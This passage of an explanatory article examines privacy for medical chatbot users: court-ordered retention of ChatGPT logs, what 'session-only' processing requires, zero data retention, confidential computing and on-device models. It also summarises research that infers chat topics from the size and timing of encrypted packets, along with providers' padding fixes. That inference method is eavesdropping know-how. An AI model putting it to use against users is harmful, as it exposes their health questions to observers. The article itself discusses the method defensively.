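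In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million chats, and told the two sides to agree on how to protect users' privacy. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe the chats as "recently discovered". According to the publishers, OpenAI had already de-identified the 78 million chats for its own use. Copies like these are easy to overlook in a privacy policy. Deleting a chat from an account may not remove a copy that the company has already unlinked from that account. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the main case was still awaiting a ruling in early November.

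A company can delete user data only when the law allows it. OpenAI promises to delete synced medical records within 30 days, but its policy makes an exception for data it must retain "for legal or security reasons", so a court could order it to keep those records too. Lawsuits also affect data held by other companies. OpenAI says Anthropic agreed to produce five million of its own users' conversations in another lawsuit.

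Data is much safer if a company never stores it, because the company then has nothing to hand over. However, a court can sometimes order the company to start storing it. In 2007, a federal court in California ordered the file-sharing search site TorrentSpy to preserve details of its users' requests that had existed only in its servers' working memory. A similar order could make a company keep users' future questions about a drug such as warfarin, but it couldn't recover past questions that were never stored.

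### What "session-only" has to mean

Session-only processing uses submitted data to answer during one session and does not store it afterwards. The data still leaves the patient's phone, because the server must hold the question in readable form while the model writes its answer.

A claim of session-only processing is hard to judge unless the developer says which data it covers, which companies must honor it, and when a session ends. The developer should specify the data because a company could delete the question but keep a summary or a memory made from it. It should also define the end of a session, which might come after each answer, when the patient closes the app, or after a day without activity.

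In the strictest sense, session-only processing means that no company that handled the question keeps the question, the answer or anything made from them after the session ends. Most products sold as private do not fully meet this definition.

| Arrangement | What may remain | Who can check | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app stores nothing, but its model provider does | The provider's logs and the app's error reports | Each company can check only its own systems | No chat history in the app |
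| Temporary chat | The provider's copy, for a limited time | The provider | No help from earlier chats |
| Zero data retention | The app's own copies, short-lived caches, and anything the contract exempts | The provider and any auditor it lets in | The provider can't look back at a harmful answer |
| Sealed hardware | Anything the software inside sends out | Outside experts, if the company publishes the software | More engineering and less monitoring |
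| Model on the user's device | Chat history, backups and crash reports | Anyone able to inspect the device and its traffic | Usually a weaker model |

### An app that forgets and a provider that doesn't

An app's developer may truthfully say "We never store your questions" while the model provider keeps every question for a month. Providers keep these logs partly to check for abuse. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that people at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent.

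The developer may also store more than it realises. When a request fails, many programs automatically save it so that an engineer can reproduce the problem. The warfarin question could then end up in an error report, perhaps on yet another company's servers. If the app writes questions to a database even briefly, a nightly backup can copy them, and deleting the originals doesn't remove the copies. To limit processing to the session, developers should keep questions out of the database and strip them from error reports.

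A temporary chat has a similar weakness, because the patient can confirm only that the chat is gone from the screen. OpenAI normally kept its own copy for up to 30 days, and while the 2025 order was in force it had to keep the copy longer.

### Zero data retention

Under a zero data retention contract, the provider keeps no logs of the conversation. These contracts are normally available to businesses, not individual patients, and often cover only some of a provider's services. Because the provider stores nothing between messages, the app has to keep the conversation at least until the session ends and resend the earlier messages with each new question. If the developer saves the conversation in a permanent database, it is still retained, and the contract protects the patient much less than its name suggests.

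Some data can also outlast the answer by minutes or hours. To save time and money, a provider may cache part of its work on a long prompt in case the next message begins the same way. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes earlier research in which an attacker using the same server could infer what other people had asked by timing the responses, because cached questions got faster ones. Contracts can also allow exceptions, such as keeping the results of automated safety checks. A developer should find out how long caches last and whether different customers share them.

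An outside auditor can inspect a provider's settings and procedures, but neither the developer nor the patient can normally see inside its servers. The developer has a legal claim if the provider breaks their contract. A patient usually has no contract with the provider and relies on the developer to have bought the right setting and switched it on.

### Sealed hardware

Confidential computing aims to replace some of that trust with a technical check. It processes data in a part of a computer that even the company running the machine isn't supposed to be able to read. For the warfarin question, it could work like this:

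1. The processor encrypts the memory that the model uses, so other software on the same machine can't read it.
2. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software running inside the protected area and signs it with a key built into the chip.
3. The patient's phone checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a public list of approved software. This step is called remote attestation.
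4. If they match, the phone encrypts the question so that only the protected area can unlock it.
5. The model answers inside the protected area, sends back an encrypted answer and erases both.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, follows this general approach. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, and Apple publishes the server software so outside researchers can examine it.

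The fingerprint shows which software is running but not whether it is trustworthy. If the approved version copies failed questions into an error log outside the protected area, the phone's check will still succeed. Someone has to read the code to find this flaw, which is possible only if the company publishes the code. The phone must also encrypt the question directly for the protected area, because if the question first passes through the app's ordinary server in readable form, that server can keep a copy.

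Sealed hardware would make an order like Wang's harder to carry out in secret. To start saving questions, the company would have to change the software, which would change the fingerprint. Phones would not connect until the company added the new version to the public list, where researchers could notice it. This works only if the company can't secretly change the list or the app that checks it. Researchers have also broken the security of several generations of this hardware, often with physical access to the machine, so it protects better against a curious employee than against a determined attacker inside the data centre.

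### A model on the patient's own device

If the model runs on the phone, no company needs to receive the question, and a court has no server logs to demand. The phone may still keep the conversation, copy it to a cloud backup or include part of it in a crash report. A patient can test whether the app works without a server by switching on aeroplane mode and asking about warfarin. Even if it answers, the app may still upload the conversation once the phone reconnects, which an expert could check by monitoring the phone's traffic.

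The main drawback of running a model on a phone is lower-quality answers. A phone has far less memory than a data centre, so it has to run a smaller model, which generally contains less information about medicines. In the study by Liu and colleagues, even Qwen3-14B, which is too large for most phones, needed package inserts to avoid most of its false statements. But a phone can also store drug labels, so a small model with access to them may be adequate for common questions.

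The patient may not need a language model for the question about two drugs. An interaction checker with its database on the phone can find the interaction between warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole without sending any data. The database goes out of date, but the app can download a complete new copy each month without revealing which drugs the patient takes. If it downloads only the entries for the patient's medicines, the request reveals that list to the server.

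Hospitals have an easier choice because they can run a larger model on their own computers. The text then stays in the building, but the hospital becomes responsible for security, updates and monitoring, and a small clinic may handle these less well than a large provider.

### Harm that leaves no record

Stored chats put a patient's privacy at risk, but they are often the only evidence of what a chatbot told the patient. Reporters and lawyers could reconstruct Bowen Wan's taper because her chats still existed. If she had used a tool that erased each session, her parents would have had a blood test and perhaps some messages to friends, but no way to show what the chatbot had advised. Even a log kept for 30 days would have been deleted seven months before they sued.

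A developer faces the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose an update makes a chatbot say that warfarin and the antibiotic are safe together. If the developer keeps no record of the chatbot's answers, it may not find out until a doctor or patient complains. It then can't contact the other people who got the same advice or tell how many there were.

Some monitoring is possible without storing conversations. Software can check each answer during the session, block one that tells a patient to double a dose, and count the blocked answers without saving their text. This catches errors the developer anticipated. It is much less useful for a new kind of mistake, because nobody can read the conversations that led to it.

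A developer could also keep a minimal record of each answer: the two drug names, the verdict ("safe" or "don't combine"), the model version and the month. The record would have no account number or free text, though a very rare drug could still help identify someone. After discovering the faulty update, the developer could count the wrong answers about warfarin. It couldn't warn the patients individually, but it could show a notice to everyone who opens the app.

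For serious errors, the developer needs the whole conversation, which the patient can choose to supply. A "report this answer" button could show exactly what it will send and ask for consent. However, a patient who believes a false reassurance has no reason to press it.

The best compromise for many consumer apps is probably to store the chat history encrypted on the patient's device and keep nothing on the server. The patient can then show the history to a doctor or lawyer, and the company has no central store for a court or intruder to target. However, the family might be unable to unlock the phone if the patient dies, and a court could still order the patient to produce the chats in the patient's own lawsuit. That order would involve one person's chats for a reason connected with that person, unlike the demand for 20 million chats.

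That compromise works less well for a chatbot that people consult every day about their treatment. Detecting a pattern like Wan's requires weeks of records and software that can act on them. The software could run on the phone, using a short list of dose changes and new symptoms. It would protect the patient only if it worked without supervision, because no one at the company would see the warning.

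### What encrypted traffic reveals

Even when no company stores anything, someone watching the network, such as an internet provider, a government or another person on a café's wifi, may be able to work out what a conversation is about. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the packets carrying them. Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it, so each answer produces a sequence of packet sizes and delays. Answers on the same subject tend to produce similar sequences.

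McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, tested whether software could learn to recognise such sequences. They sent 28 models many versions of a question about one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. Their best method, which recognised the topic but did not recover the words, scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, on a scale where guessing would score about 50%.

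The paper also estimates that for 17 models, an observer could catch at least a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the target topic. That estimate is shaky, because even if the software had raised no false alarm on any of the 11,716 unrelated questions, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.6 per 10,000. An observer who caught a fifth of the target conversations would then get an average of 0.2 correct alarms and up to 2.6 false ones per 10,000 conversations, so more than nine alarms in ten could be wrong. McDonald and Bar Or advise a cautious reading, though they expect that longer conversations and more training data would help an attacker.

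The experiment didn't include medical questions. An observer would have to choose a subject such as blood thinners in advance and train software to recognise it. This seems more practical for a government or large internet provider than for a stranger in a café, but an employer that runs its own network might also want to know which staff ask about a particular illness.

Several companies changed their systems after Microsoft told them about the problem. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reports that OpenAI and Microsoft began adding random text of varying length to each piece of an answer, and that Mistral added a similar feature. Paganini reports in *AI chat privacy at risk* that xAI also adopted a fix. In a test on one model, the random text reduced the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or think this is probably enough to remove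 the practical risk from current methods, although 92.9% is still far better than guessing.

Sending several words together or adding fake packets also helps with most models, though fake packets can double or triple the traffic. None of these fixes removes the leak completely. *NetEcho* (2025) examines seven real chatbot services, concludes that their existing defences don't work in practice, and presents a method that aims to reconstruct both questions and answers.

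A patient can avoid asking sensitive questions on public wifi or use a virtual private network (VPN), which hides the traffic from whoever runs the wifi. The VPN company can then observe the traffic, and not every such company is trustworthy. Urban VPN Proxy, for example, copied chatbot conversations. An app could also wait and send the whole answer at once. This hides the sequence but not the total length, and the patient waits longer for the first word. Running the model on the phone solves the problem because the answer doesn't cross the network. It still does with zero data retention and sealed hardware, so those protections aren't enough by themselves.

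### Choosing an arrangement in medicine

In a hospital, "session-only" should usually describe the AI company's copy of a chat, not the hospital's. If a patient asks about warfarin through a chatbot on the hospital's portal, the hospital can save the question and answer in the medical record, where a doctor can review them, while the model provider works under both a business associate agreement and zero data retention. The hospital needs both contracts because a business associate agreement doesn't by itself require the provider to store nothing, and zero data retention doesn't make a provider comply with HIPAA.

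Deciding when to delete data is harder with software that listens to an appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. Deleting the recording once the doctor has approved the note protects anything private the patient mentioned in passing. But if the patient said "I take warfarin" and the software left it out, deleting the recording removes the only proof. The clinic could keep recordings for a few days, long enough for the patient to read the note and correct it.

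A pharmacist checking whether two drugs interact doesn't need a stored conversation, so a local interaction database or a session-only tool is a good fit. Software that manages a patient's warfarin dose does need stored records, because it has to compare blood tests and doses over months. An investigator would need the same history after a bleed.

Consumers have fewer options. Health in ChatGPT depends on stored records, so it can't be session-only. A patient who uses ChatGPT without connecting records can choose a temporary chat or delete an ordinary one afterwards, but OpenAI doesn't promise to erase either immediately. ChatGPT Enterprise was exempt from the 2025 order, but if an employee asks it about warfarin, the employer decides how long to keep the question.

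A small app built on OpenAI's standard API could tell users, "We don't store your question. OpenAI, which runs the model, normally keeps it for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires." This is less appealing than "Your questions are never stored," but the patient in June 2025 would have known that OpenAI might keep the question for more than 30 days.
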